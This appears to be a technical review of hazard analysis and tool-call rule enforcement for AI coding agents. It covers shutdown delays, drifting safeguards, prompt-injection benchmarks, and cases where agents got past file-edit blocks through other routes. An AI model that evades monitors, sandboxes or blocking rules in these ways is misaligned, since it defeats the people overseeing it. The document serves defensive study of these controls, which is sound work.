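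At Anthropic, an AI monitor flags transcripts, an automated stage discards most of the flags, and another summarises the rest. This safeguard itself creates the hazard described in H-3 if a researcher reads only the summaries. The matching constraint requires that people also have the data in a form that has not been filtered or interpreted exclusively by automated components. One way to meet it would be to read randomly chosen raw transcripts regularly.

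### Preventing, detecting and recovering

Each hazard yields three constraints. The system must stay out of the hazardous state, something must detect and correct that state if the system enters it, and the company must be able to recover if losses have already occurred. For H-1, the company must restrict permissions to the minimum the current task requires. If the agent has excess permissions anyway, the system must detect and revoke them before the agent uses them. If the agent has already used them and caused losses, the company must undo all the resulting changes, including any accounts the agent created and any further credentials it obtained.

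These three constraints belong in different places. The execution environment can enforce the minimum once somebody has defined it. Detecting a mismatch is harder because it requires comparing permissions with the task. The server has a record of the permissions and the harness has the text of the task, so one of them needs information from the other. Recovery requires finding everything the agent touched, which takes logs from several layers and people with the authority to reverse the changes. A company that treats H-1 as a single item will probably add prevention and overlook detection and recovery.

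The constraints for H-6 require the latency of oversight to be shorter than the agent's "operational velocity", which mistakenly compares a time with a speed. They are best read as repeating the earlier inequality, in which oversight must finish before the harm is done. As a fallback, if the agent is working faster than its overseers can follow, the system must slow it down or hold its output until they have caught up. Both options belong in the harness or the execution environment, since a monitor that only reads transcripts can do neither.

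For H-8, Carlucci and colleagues want other ways to stop an agent if the normal shutdown fails. Examples include terminating the machines it runs on, isolating the network and revoking its credentials. All of these work from outside the agent and don't need its cooperation.

### Three controllers and seven control actions

The control structure has three controllers: safety and security oversight, a software engineer, and the coding agent. The company's codebase is the main controlled process. The controllers have seven control actions in total.

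| Controller | Control actions | Example of an unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security oversight | Shut down an agent instance; replace its output with a trusted model's response | Shuts the agent down too late, after it has produced harmful output |
| Software engineer | Shut down an agent instance; give chat commands; change permissions | Leaves permissions unchanged when they exceed what the task requires |
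| Coding agent | Write code; run shell commands | Writes code after the engineer has cancelled the task |

Carlucci and colleagues considered the four ways each action can be unsafe and identified 22 unsafe control actions. Some involve too much intervention, such as shutting down an agent that is working normally. In one of the loss scenarios, this can be dangerous because the shutdown may come between the destructive and constructive halves of an operation, for instance after the agent has removed an old table but before it has written the new one.

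The list has some gaps. No action has an entry for stopping too soon or continuing too long, although a temporary permission that stays in place after its task ends is a familiar problem (the paper covers it as a failure to change permissions). Shell commands have no entry for timing, yet a deletion that runs before the backup has finished is dangerous purely because of the order. Although the paper counts the engineer as a controlled process, none of the seven actions is directed at the engineer, so this part of the analysis leaves out the rules, training and deadlines that shape how an engineer uses the agent. These gaps are a good reason to treat the list as a first draft, and an analyst with access to a real company could fill them quite easily.

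### A shutdown that comes too late

The paper examines in more detail one unsafe control action, in which oversight shuts down an agent only after it has produced dangerous or harmful output. The example is meant to illustrate H-4, a mismatch between the safeguards and the model. A shutdown procedure that was quick enough for an earlier model that paused often for instructions may be much too slow for one that works alone for hours. The full table also links the late shutdown to H-1 and H-2, but not to H-6, the hazard of an agent outrunning its overseers, which seems to fit best.

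Four loss scenarios lead to the late shutdown. Suppose an agent on an overnight task starts loosening the access rules of an internal service without being asked.

Company procedure can delay stopping an agent even when the alert arrives promptly and the engineer on call understands it. For example, the rules may require a manager's agreement before anyone stops a production job, and the manager may be asleep. In Thomas's classification, this is unsafe controller behaviour with correct feedback. The company can fix this in the organisation layer by authorising whoever is on call to stop an agent first and justify it later.

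**Feedback can be missing or delayed in transit.** The logs record the change to the access rules but are still queued for the monitor, so the engineer has the authority to act but no information to act on. A check in the harness before the command runs doesn't depend on that queue.

People can miss an important alert even when it arrives on time, because it is among several hundred others that are nearly all harmless. A more sensitive monitor could make this worse. Better filtering would help but might discard the alert that matters. Narrower permissions would also help, because they leave fewer actions to monitor.

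**Earlier propagation through automated pipelines.** By the time of the shutdown, the agent has already committed the change and an automated release has picked it up. The shutdown stops the agent as intended, but the loosened rules are already live. This is a fault in how the process responds, and the fix belongs in the CI pipeline, which can hold changes of this kind for approval and make releases easy to reverse.

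A better stop button would not help in any of the four cases, because the button works in all of them. Here STPA is most useful for placing controls, because a single table entry that a reader might file under "improve emergency shutdown" leads to changes in the company's rules, the harness, the agent's permissions and the release process.

The paper's cross-references are incomplete here too. In one of its other scenarios, a shutdown command must pass through an intermediate controller, which adds delay, but the table links this scenario only to a shutdown that never comes. In another, processes that the agent started earlier keep running after the agent has stopped. The table lists this scenario only under the engineer's failure to shut down, though it would hinder oversight just as much.

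### Scenarios drafted by a language model

Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to draft about 250 loss scenarios, or about eleven for each unsafe control action, and these were independently verified. The scenarios were far too specific to be useful for such a simple control structure, so a separate instance of the model grouped them into general types, which the paper calls archetypes. There are about 30 archetypes according to the text, but the table lists 35: ten for unsafe controller behaviour, nine for unsafe feedback, seven for the control path and nine for the process itself.

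Many of the archetypes would be familiar to a safety engineer in any industry. For example, people stop reacting to a warning that has so far been harmless, or an overseer assumes that somebody else is handling the problem. Others are more specific to software, such as a credential that still works after an engineer has withdrawn the permission behind it. In that case, the execution environment has failed to carry out the organisation's correct decision.

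According to the paper, help from a language model can skew which scenarios people consider and does not guarantee coverage. A second instance did the grouping, and if both instances miss the same kind of cause, the grouping will not reveal the omission. The common-cause problem therefore applies to the analysis itself. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that performs hazard analysis with a language model, and identifies hazards such as unlogged model calls and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. A complete log of prompts and model versions would at least let another analyst examine how 250 scenarios were reduced to 35.

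*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) supplies a table of causes that analysts can use as prompts in the fourth step of STPA, instead of drafting every cause from scratch. The table covers a single control loop in which people oversee a system containing AI. Several entries are relevant to the late shutdown. The people in charge may know that they should switch the system off but be unwilling to because the business has come to depend on it. They may relax a control after a quiet period that was due to luck. Or they may underestimate the model and have safeguards designed for a weaker one.

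Barrett and colleagues tried the table on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to search chat messages for bomb threats, and found it straightforward to apply. They left out management hierarchies, automated AI controllers and interactions among several agents, so the table omits much of what surrounds a coding agent in a large company. Sean Fillingham co-wrote this paper and the June 2026 analysis, so their similarities are not independent confirmation. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) examined an AI agent doing research inside an AI company and found human, organisational, operational, technical and feedback causes.

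### Gaps in the published plans

STECA starts from a concept of operations, a document written early in a project that describes who will control what, by which actions and with what feedback. C. H. Fleming set out the method in a 2015 MIT thesis. The analyst checks whether each control loop is complete, whether the plan covers the necessary safety responsibilities, and whether the controllers coordinate. AI companies do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for their generic developer.

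They then made two passes. In the first, they used only the companies' own published documents and enacted law. If these did not name a controller or feedback channel that the plan needed, they recorded it as absent rather than guessing, except for practices so universal that their omission from the documents was not evidence of absence. In the second pass, they compared the resulting requirements with outside evidence, such as research, investigative journalism and whistleblower accounts, and marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. Outsiders cannot check a requirement marked "unknown" until a company discloses the missing information.

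The resulting model is much more detailed than the one for STPA. It has 15 controllers (five AI systems, four pieces of infrastructure and six people or human roles) and 21 control relationships. The first pass produced about 50 items about completeness and consistency.

The published documents describe enforcement and monitoring in some detail. The open questions about these are mostly quantitative: whether 30 minutes is fast enough, whether reviewers can keep up with the volume of code, and how much risk lies in the code that some checks exclude. The documents give much less detail about who decides which rules to enforce.

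The documents describe four mechanisms without naming anyone as the author of the policy behind them: access control, the list of commands an agent may run without approval, the sandbox, and a set of automated tests that flag changes violating security-relevant properties of the codebase. This gap matters for the list of commands, for example, because each command an engineer adds to save a few interruptions may be reasonable, but after a year the agent can run many commands that nobody approved as a set. Code review does not catch this, because a reviewer looks at one change at a time.

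Four further control actions appear in the documents with no owner at all:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing quarterly summaries of it
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California's SB 53, a transparency law for developers of the most capable models, requires the risk assessment and summaries. It also requires companies to report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The public record does not show who inside the company would notice that the 24 hours had started.

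The documents name an executive-level safety officer who may authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete. The paper's table also credits this officer with decisions to "authorise or restrict" deployment scope, so someone can refuse a deployment in advance. But the documents name no one with authority to withdraw a model already in use, which is the authority that matters in a late shutdown.

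All of these findings point to the organisation layer, even the ones about sandboxes and command lists. A sandbox can enforce its settings exactly while those settings get steadily looser. Carlucci and colleagues note that an owner may well exist inside the company without appearing in its publications. The lack of a named owner is therefore weak evidence about how the company works, though it is good evidence that outsiders cannot check.

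### Safeguards that weaken in ordinary use

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed FRAM. The analyst divides work into functions, such as "integrate changes into the codebase", and records what each one needs and produces. Two functions are coupled when the output of one serves as an input, a resource or a control for the other. The analyst then considers what happens if several functions perform at the poor end of their normal range at once, even though each is still acceptable on its own.

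Carlucci and colleagues describe the system as six functions. Four are everyday activities: a developer works with the agent, the agent writes and runs code, the pipeline and its reviewers integrate the changes, and the monitoring team oversees the agents. The other two are background functions: one supplies computers and networks, and the other sets policies and permissions. Integration depends on most of the other functions, because the decision to accept a change draws on the developer's submission, the agent's code and explanation, the review rules and, in principle, the monitor's risk score. In practice, the score may arrive after the reviewer has accepted the change.

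#### Correlated drift

The policy function shapes all four everyday activities by setting the agent's instructions and sandbox settings, the review requirements, the alert thresholds and the coding standards. Over several months, people add exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review requirements unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision makes sense to the person who makes it. But because people are responding to the same pressures, mainly productivity, alert fatigue and growing trust in the agent, the safeguards all loosen together.

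The earlier beta-factor example, in which three layers together missed about 2% of dangerous commands, illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose drift doubles each layer's miss rate from 10% to 20% and raises the shared fraction from a fifth to a half. The joint miss rate is then 0.5 × 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.2)³, or about 10%, which is roughly the miss rate of a single layer before the drift.

This finding points to the organisation layer and fits closely with the STECA result, since nobody will tighten a policy again if nobody owns it. However, the loss appears in every other layer, so someone who reviewed only one of them would probably find a small and defensible change.

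#### A change of model

When the company replaces the agent's model with a newer one, the agent's behaviour changes suddenly, but the monitor's thresholds and the reviewers' expectations still fit the old model. This mismatch can happen when staff get access to a new model before the company has finished testing it or adapted the monitors. The relevant hazards are H-4 and H-5.

The change occurs in the model layer, but the organisation can address it by requiring someone to retest the safeguards before a new model goes into use. The pattern is also a reason to prefer controls that don't depend on how a particular model behaves. A read-only account restricts a new model in the same way as the old one, as long as the permissions hold, whereas a monitor trained to recognise the old model's mistakes has to be retrained.

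#### Agent-written code as the baseline

The agent writes code, the reviewer accepts it, and the agent reads it as context for its next task. With each round, more of the codebase is the agent's own work, including tests and documentation. Carlucci and colleagues call this codebase saturation. Any systematic bias in the agent gradually enters the tests and baselines that are supposed to reveal it.

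For example, suppose an agent tends to leave out a permission check in one kind of function and writes no test for it. After a few hundred changes, the omission looks like a convention in the codebase, both to the agent and to a reviewer who compares new code with old. This is an unintended case of H-7, evaluation criteria under the influence of the system they evaluate. The company can guard against it in the CI pipeline by keeping a set of tests that the agent cannot edit and that people or independent tools maintain.

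#### Reviewers anchored by the agent's explanation

The agent submits its code with an explanation of what the code does and why. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code matches it, and is less likely to judge independently whether the code is safe. Carlucci and colleagues stress that careful reviewers are anchored too, so time pressure is not the cause. The explanation may be wrong without any intent to deceive, for example when the agent mistakenly describes a security check as redundant.

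This finding concerns human review, which spans the CI pipeline and the organisation layer. Showing reviewers the code before the explanation would be easy to try. The analysis does not measure how strong the anchoring is, so it can't be used to estimate how much this change would help.

#### How far FRAM fits an AI agent

FRAM normally assumes that technology varies little and people vary a lot. The analysis had to override this assumption because an AI agent's output varies as much as a person's, while the agent works at the speed and scale of a machine. FRAM also assumes that everyone involved is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it would be a poor guide to an agent that deliberately worked against its safeguards. None of the four patterns requires such an agent.

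They also discarded two candidate patterns. One, in which information leaked through side effects, was unrealistic given the controls they had assumed. The other turned out to be ordinary software quality management. The first case shows that the method can produce a plausible story that fails a check against the existing controls. Discarding these two patterns makes the four that remain a little more credible.

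More basically, FRAM is a method for studying work as people actually do it, preferably by watching them, and Carlucci and colleagues had only documents describing how the work is supposed to go. The couplings between functions appear in those documents, but only a company's own records over time could show whether its permissions are actually drifting.

### What the analysis cannot decide

All three methods are affected by the same dependence on public sources. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) notes that analysts carrying out STPA typically consult designers, managers, engineers and operators, who each know different parts of the system. In that project, participants helped to map the system, and the researchers used their maps in a full STPA. Nobody inside an AI company helped to map the system for the June 2026 analysis. An engineer there might have quickly pointed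 out, for example, that a certain alert already pages three people, or that everyone ignores it.

Carlucci and colleagues were surprised to find that public material was enough to build a plausible control structure and identify meaningful hazards. They do not claim that the hazards occur in practice, and how well they match reported incidents is a separate question. They also decline to rank the hazards. A ranking without figures on how often things go wrong and how much damage follows would give a false impression of precision. A reader with a limited budget therefore gets no advice on whether to fix excessive permissions or slow monitoring first.

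The analysis's level of abstraction is probably its most serious limit for deciding where to place controls. To stay readable, the STPA diagram combines monitoring, code review, the CI pipeline, sandboxing and access control into larger loops. The agent "runs shell commands" that affect the codebase, with no separate controllers between them for the harness, the sandbox or the pipeline. The analysis can identify a command that exceeds its task as unsafe, but it cannot show which of these layers should stop it. The seven control actions also omit the approval of a code change, although the paper's glossary gives it as an example of a control action and H-2 depends on it.

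The STECA model does separate these parts. Its infrastructure controllers include a mechanism that examines each command, a sandbox that limits what any command can do, and a framework that tests security-relevant code. Its human controllers include the people who approve commands and review code. An STPA that began from this list would take much longer, but it could compare the layers directly. For future work, the authors recommend running STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM. They ran all three in parallel because of practical constraints, so the STPA did not benefit from the more detailed STECA model.

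They also say what information would take the analysis further. A detailed description of the control architecture could show whether each control has an owner and a feedback channel. To find out whether the controls are weakening, an auditor would need figures over time:

- the share of agent activity that the monitors cover
- the time from an alert to an intervention
- the amount of agent-written code relative to the number of reviewers, with sampled checks of review quality
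- the number and age of exceptions to permissions and sandbox rules

The last of these would be simple to collect, and a two-year-old exception with no owner would be direct evidence of drift. Some of the figures could also help an attacker, since they show what nobody is monitoring. Carlucci and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish aggregated or redacted indicators and give the full data in confidence to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute.

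## Turning hazards into rules enforced on tool calls

A harness can enforce a constraint such as "the agent must not reveal private information" only after someone has turned it into a test on individual tool calls. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for doing this that starts with STPA and produces formal rules.

### From losses to specifications

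The example is an assistant that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. It has tools to list events, change an event and send an email. The user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting, and agrees to move the meeting. The assistant moves it and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues. No attacker is involved, and every tool works correctly.

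The analysis starts with the stakeholders, here the user and the other people invited to meetings. The analyst lists what each of them values and counts harm to any of those things as a loss. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The other attendees value timely news, so hearing late about a change is also a loss. The analyst then looks for behaviour that could cause each loss, decides which losses are serious enough to act on, and writes requirements. Under these requirements, the calendar agent must include only essential event details in notification emails, and nothing private unless the user authorises it. It must also promptly notify everyone else attending whenever it changes an event.

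A program cannot test for "private" or "promptly", so the next step replaces each requirement with a specification that it can check. The privacy requirement becomes a constraint on data flow. An event's details must be hidden from anyone not attending it, anything derived from those details carries at least the same restriction, and an email must leave out anything its recipient may not see. The notification requirement becomes a constraint on the order of tool calls. The agent must email every attendee directly after each change to an event.

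With the privacy specification, no part of the system has to judge whether a medical appointment is sensitive. The appointment's details cannot go to the colleagues because they are not on its attendee list. However, the rule is blunt and would also stop the agent from explaining that a meeting clashes with a trip to the dentist.

Doshi and colleagues use a shortened form of STPA. They don't draw a control structure or work through a table of unsafe control actions, so their analysis produces a set of rules for the agent's own tool calls. It would probably not reveal a policy without an owner, a problem Carlucci and colleagues found several times.

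### Four kinds of rule and three labels

Doshi and colleagues sort the resulting rules into four kinds. They use "flow" for both the movement of data and the order of calls.

- A blocklist rule denies a flow outright. Private data may not go into an email.
- A mustlist rule requires a flow. An email to each attendee must follow every change.
- An allowlist rule lets a safe flow proceed without asking. The first notification to each attendee after a change needs no approval.
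- A confirmation rule puts an ambiguous or high-stakes flow to the user, such as an email that would include private information.

A developer can use these rules to set how much freedom the agent has. A cautious developer might block all emails once the agent has listed the calendar's events. Another might hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, or allow any email that follows an approved template.

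The mustlist is the hardest to enforce, because a harness can block a call but cannot make a model issue one. The harness can enforce "Run the tests before committing" by blocking the commit until the tests have run. That approach does not work for "Send an email after every change". The harness would have to send the email itself or block all other calls until the agent sent it, and the agent could still break the rule by stopping.

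All four kinds depend on information about tools and data that a harness normally lacks. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of describing tools to a model. In MCP, annotations that provide this information are optional and few. Doshi and colleagues propose making three labels mandatory. The capability label records whether a tool can read, write or execute, the confidentiality label marks data as sensitive or not, and the trust label marks a tool's output as verified or untrusted. A harness could then block private data from flowing to any tool that writes to the outside world. A label can also be set to "unsure", which would trigger a confirmation.

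### What the Alloy check covers

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea by modelling the calendar agent in Alloy, a language based on relational logic. The model contains execution steps, tools, messages and labels. Alloy's analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed size for one that breaks a stated property.

Without any rules, the analyser quickly found a sequence in which private data reached an external email. With the rules and confirmation steps, it found none. It also confirmed that useful sequences were still possible, such as creating an event, moving it and emailing the participants without a leak. This second check is needed because a policy that blocked everything would also pass the first.

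The check is bounded, so a longer sequence might still break the rules. It also assumes the labels are correct, so a private event labeled "public" would pass. The check did not involve a language model or a real calendar, and the policy engine that would intercept actual calls was still future work in January 2026. The result is best read as evidence that the rules are consistent and sufficient on paper.

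### Rules are controllers too

A rule that blocks tool calls is a controller, and like any controller it can act wrongly. Hong and colleagues had already used STPA this way on their trail-recommending assistant, treating its language model as an unreliable component and designing controllers around it. For each hazard, they looked for designs that would prevent it, make it rarer, make it less likely to cause a loss, or limit the damage. A language model helped them generate 10 to 15 candidates per hazard, some of them impractical. They then worked through three hazards, including the lack of any monitoring, for which they chose a dashboard with human oversight.

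Steps three and four of STPA showed that this first design was naive, because nothing in it ensured that an operator would look at the dashboard, detect problems, or keep looking after a run of false alarms. Hong and colleagues revised it to include automated alerts, a process for finding and removing false ones, and a named person who checks in with the operator every month. Most of the revision is work for people, although the original problem was an unreliable model.

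Rules on tool calls are also worth checking. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn two written customer-service policies into rules and counted the faulty ones. Among the candidate rules, 37% of the 79 for an airline and 13% of the 53 for a retailer named real tools but could not have worked properly. One policy said to authenticate the customer before any action, but the resulting rule blocked every tool until authentication, including the two that perform it, so no conversation could have got started. Another rule required the customer's approval to look up a flight. Simple checks against the tools' published descriptions caught these faults without formal proof.

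Such checks cannot find a rule that runs but means the wrong thing. One telecoms policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the resulting rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old transcripts. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs where the agent had completed its task correctly. Any team with logs of its agent's past work could run the same test before enabling a rule.

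### A rule set for a coding agent

Developers already write down many rules for their coding agents. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the instruction files from 64 popular code repositories and found 1,361 statements that require, forbid or set conditions on an action. About 17% concern reasoning or style of communication, which software cannot observe in the agent's actions. Another 38% depend on the contents of files and suit an automatic code checker. A further 29% can be checked from a single command, file access or network connection, and the remaining 16% depend on a sequence of events. Most of the rules that software could check leave out a necessary detail, such as which command runs the tests, and somebody has to supply it from the project or the task.

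Suppose the online shop gives its agent a shell, a repository tool that commits changes and a database tool that runs queries. The rules might look like this.

| Hazard | Rule on tool calls | Kind | What the harness can miss | Limit outside the harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent destroys live customer data | Deny deletions through the database tool | Blocklist | A script with its own database connection | Read-only account; no live key within the shell's reach |
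| Untested code reaches customers | Refuse a commit unless the tests have passed since the last edit | Mustlist | A commit made inside a script; tests the agent has weakened | Protected tests in the CI pipeline |
| Customer data leaves the company | Deny outside connections after the agent has read customer records | Blocklist | A connection opened by a program the shell started | Network limits in the sandbox; invented customer data |
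| Text planted in a web page changes the agent's settings | Ask before changing settings after reading outside text | Confirmation | Which files a shell command changes | Read-only settings files |
| Needless requests wear out the approver | Let file reading and searches run freely | Allowlist | A private file among those read | A sandbox that contains only the project's files |

The deletion rule can check every access to the database (complete mediation) only if the database tool alone holds the database credentials. Even then, a stored procedure with a harmless name may delete rows, so the account should also be read-only.

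The rule about tests comes from a real project in Zheng and colleagues' collection. It requires the test command to have succeeded since the most recent change to the source code.

Some of these rules need information that an ordinary harness lacks. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a shell tool that by default denies commands such as recursive deletion and pushing to a shared repository, and runs about a dozen read-only commands without asking. The tool keeps no record of which files a command touched. In that harness, the confirmation rule for settings files could not cover shell commands, so only the sandbox could protect those files from them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends controlling a program's environment variables as well as its access to files and the network, and withholding credentials unless somebody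 explicitly grants them.

### Violations and task success side by side

Most tests of such rules involve prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in data the agent will read. AgentDojo, a common benchmark for these attacks, simulates office, travel and banking tasks.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every tool call against rules on the tool's name and arguments. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes updates as the work proceeds. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, then determines whether each update permits anything new. Progent automatically applies updates that only narrow the permissions, but somebody has to approve any that widen them, which happened with 6% of updates. NOMOS instead takes its rules from an organisation's written policy, fixes them in advance, and calls no model while the agent works.

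| System | Test | Attacks or violations, without → with | Task success, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, run by its developers | AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Progent, run by Yu and colleagues | AgentDojo banking | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
| NOMOS | AgentDojo banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| NOMOS | Airline service | 66.3% → 2.6% | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| NOMOS | Retail service | 30.8% → 6.9% | 52.4% → 50.2% |

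The AgentDojo rows show successful attacks, with task success measured in runs without an attack. The airline and retail rows show the share of data-changing calls that broke a written policy, with no attacker present. Shi and colleagues had Progent accept every widening of permissions automatically, to imitate a careless user, so their 1.0% is a pessimistic figure for that setup. Yu and colleagues cite the success figures in the first row from an earlier version of the Progent paper.

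In the rerun of Progent, a 26-billion-parameter open model acted as the agent and also wrote the rules. Twelve of the sixteen attacks that still succeeded involved two requests to pay a bill. Neither request named the recipient's account, so rules derived from them could not specify which account to pay. NOMOS did better with a standing rule that payments may go only to parties the user has named or paid before. However, Yu and colleagues wrote that banking policy themselves and revised it once after looking at runs without attacks.

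The rules appear to have helped the agent in the airline test. A forbidden cancellation corrupts the booking records and fails the task, so refusing it gives the agent another chance. The gain on a single attempt could be noise, but the gain in tasks completed on all of two, three or four attempts is statistically significant. The number of changes the agent made also fell, from 353 to 116. In retail, the number of changes hardly fell, but violations still dropped by more than three quarters.

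The results are much worse when a legitimate task requires the agent to act on something it has found by reading. NOMOS's rules reduced task success by up to 76 points on one AgentDojo suite, because a rule that accepts only targets the user has named rejects the targets the agent discovers along with those an attacker has planted. Coding agents find most of their targets by reading, since a developer who asks for a fix to the invoice page does not name the file, the function or the test.

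Information-flow designs are meant to make this distinction by tracking where each piece of data came from. CaMeL, one of the best known, derives the steps of a task from the user's request alone, so that data read later cannot change them. According to Yu and colleagues, it eliminated attacks for some models and lowered task success by 3 to 32 points, depending on the model. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also used 2.8 times as many tokens. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking the provenance of each call just before it runs lowered task success by at most three points and gave the lowest attack rate in 62 of 79 comparisons.

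All these figures come from benchmarks. In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 355 papers on building agents and found limited evidence from agents in sustained operation. The smallest share of those papers dealt with requirements, where a hazard analysis would belong.

### Agents with a general shell

Doshi and colleagues restrict their proposal to agents with a narrow task, because they think precise safety requirements are too difficult to state for a general-purpose one. This is a serious objection to using their method on coding agents. The calendar agent's email tool does one thing, so its labels are informative. A shell can read, write, execute and send, so its labels would have to include all four capabilities for every command. Any rule based on those labels must then either block nearly all commands or allow nearly all of them.

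Rules that check only the shell's command text often miss violations carried out through a script or another program. Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from their collection and had a model produce 190 short work sessions, some of which broke a rule directly and some through a script or another program. Pattern matching on tool calls led to the right outcome in 45.3% of sessions, and almost never when the forbidden effect was hidden inside a harmless-looking program. ActPlane, which enforces the rules in the operating system's kernel, reached 75.8%. It still intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 sessions that broke no rule, mostly because the model that translated the rules had made them too broad.

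*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports a similar gap in three coding tools in everyday use. Their limits apply to individual tools, not to everything the agent runs. In one of them, the file-editing tool blocked writes outside the project folder, but the agent completed the write by another route in all five runs with a real model. In four of those runs, it did so after the file-editing tool had blocked the write.

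An agent's response to a refusal also depends on its wording. When ActPlane's refusal messages included which rule applied and what to do instead, agents went on to comply in 97.7% of detected violations, compared with 31.4% when they received a bare error message. Rule authors should therefore write the error message for a blocking rule as carefully as the rule itself.

#### Labels below the shell

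Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, offer the most direct answer to the objection. They do not try to predict from a command's text what it will do. Flowsh runs the command in a sandbox, records which files it opens and which servers it contacts, and works out a label from them:

*label of the command = agent's context ⊔ files opened ⊔ servers contacted*

The symbol ⊔ combines labels by keeping the strictest restrictions. If any input is untrusted, the result is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carl may read one file, and Bob, Carl and Dina may read another, only Bob and Carl may read anything derived from both. Flowsh holds file changes in a separate layer until the command ends, then applies them if the label permits and otherwise asks the user. It checks network requests before they leave because nobody can recall them. Every changed file keeps its label for later sessions.

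This design needs no capability label because Flowsh observes the effects. Kim and colleagues compared it with three sandboxes and with a simpler scheme that treats all shell output as untrusted and confidential. Doshi and colleagues' labels would work much like this simpler scheme if applied to a shell. The results below are for agents that have nobody available to approve their actions.

| Setup | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Command-line tasks completed |
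|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox, everything allowed | 100% | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Standard sandbox | 7.7% | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox | 0% | 47.1% | 2.2% |
| One label for all shell output | 0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| Flowsh | 0% | 58.8% | 61.8% |

On the command-line tasks, tracking each command's inputs gave nearly three times the completion rate of the coarse labels. The objection is therefore correct about labels on the shell as a whole but much weaker against labels on what each command reads. With the standard sandbox, the agent completed slightly more command-line tasks than with Flowsh and many more office tasks, but three of 39 attacks succeeded. The attacks were variations on the office tasks, and the test assumed the worst case, in which the attacker fully controls the model once it has read the planted text.

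Approval closes part of the gap. With an approver who never made a mistake, Flowsh completed 88.2% of the office tasks and 67.8% of the command-line tasks. It asked for approval an average of 0.4 times per completed command-line task, compared with 9.7 for a lax sandbox that asked about every call it could not guarantee to be safe. Real approvers make mistakes, and Kim and colleagues have not tested whether the information Flowsh provides would help them. Flowsh also made tasks take 17% to 34% longer.

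The shop still has two weaknesses. First, the rules in this evaluation stop only actions that untrusted data may have influenced, so an agent that has read only trusted data may still overwrite a protected file or send out confidential data by mistake. Kim and colleagues say that stricter rules could cover such mistakes but would require more approvals. Second, Flowsh checks the destination of a network request but not the database statement inside it, so a mistaken deletion sent to a permitted database would go through. Zheng and colleagues found a similar limit in ActPlane, which missed changes to a database inside a separate service. Only the database account's permissions can reliably prevent such changes.

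The labels also have to be right. Flowsh assigns one label to each server, even though a site like GitHub hosts the work of millions of people. The Flowsh evaluation treated package registries as trusted, but the known risks of coding agents listed in *SideKernel* (2026) include malware installed under package names that a model invented. Doshi and colleagues accept that labels from an open tool market would need certification or trusted vendors. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) describes a proxy that hides unauthorised tools from the model. The proxy reduced unauthorised calls to zero, on the assumption that nobody has tampered with the tool registry.

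#### What a sandbox costs

A plain sandbox works without labels and only requires a decision about what the agent may access. Davidovich and colleagues measured how such restrictions affected twelve coding agents on 89 command-line tasks. Their strictest setting removed administrator rights, made most of the file system read-only and limited the network to a fixed list of sites. Task success fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. They did not measure how much the restrictions improved security.

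The losses were quite predictable. Seven tasks were impossible under the restrictions. On 32 others, the benchmark's own solution no longer worked but a different one did, and the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the remaining 50, the rate hardly changed. A company could run its existing build and test scripts under a proposed sandbox to see in advance which jobs it would disrupt.

Starting a sandbox also adds little delay. *Sandlock* (2026) reports an overhead of about five milliseconds. Even so, many agents run without one. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents and found that, in July 2026, several had no sandbox, including OpenCode and Aider, and that Claude Code had one the user had to switch on. *SideKernel* reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most users of coding agents do not run them in a sandbox.

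## Experiments on instructions, tests, review and teams of agents

Many constraints on a coding agent exist only as sentences in an instruction file, tests in a pipeline, or duties assigned to a person, not as rules on tool calls. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments on how well such controls work.

### Written rules and prohibitions

Software projects give agents standing instructions in a file such as AGENTS.md, which many harnesses load automatically when a session starts. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of these files, found a median length of 818 words. Of the projects with such files, 79.3% include a rule on the agent's own behaviour, and about half require the agent to verify its work before declaring it done.

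Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared 621 versions of such files with 6,541 commits that agents made in the same projects. Agents complied more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into ones they followed consistently and ones they never followed. An observational study like this can't show whether the instructions caused the behavior, because an agent that always runs the tests would comply with a rule to run them even if it hadn't read the rule.

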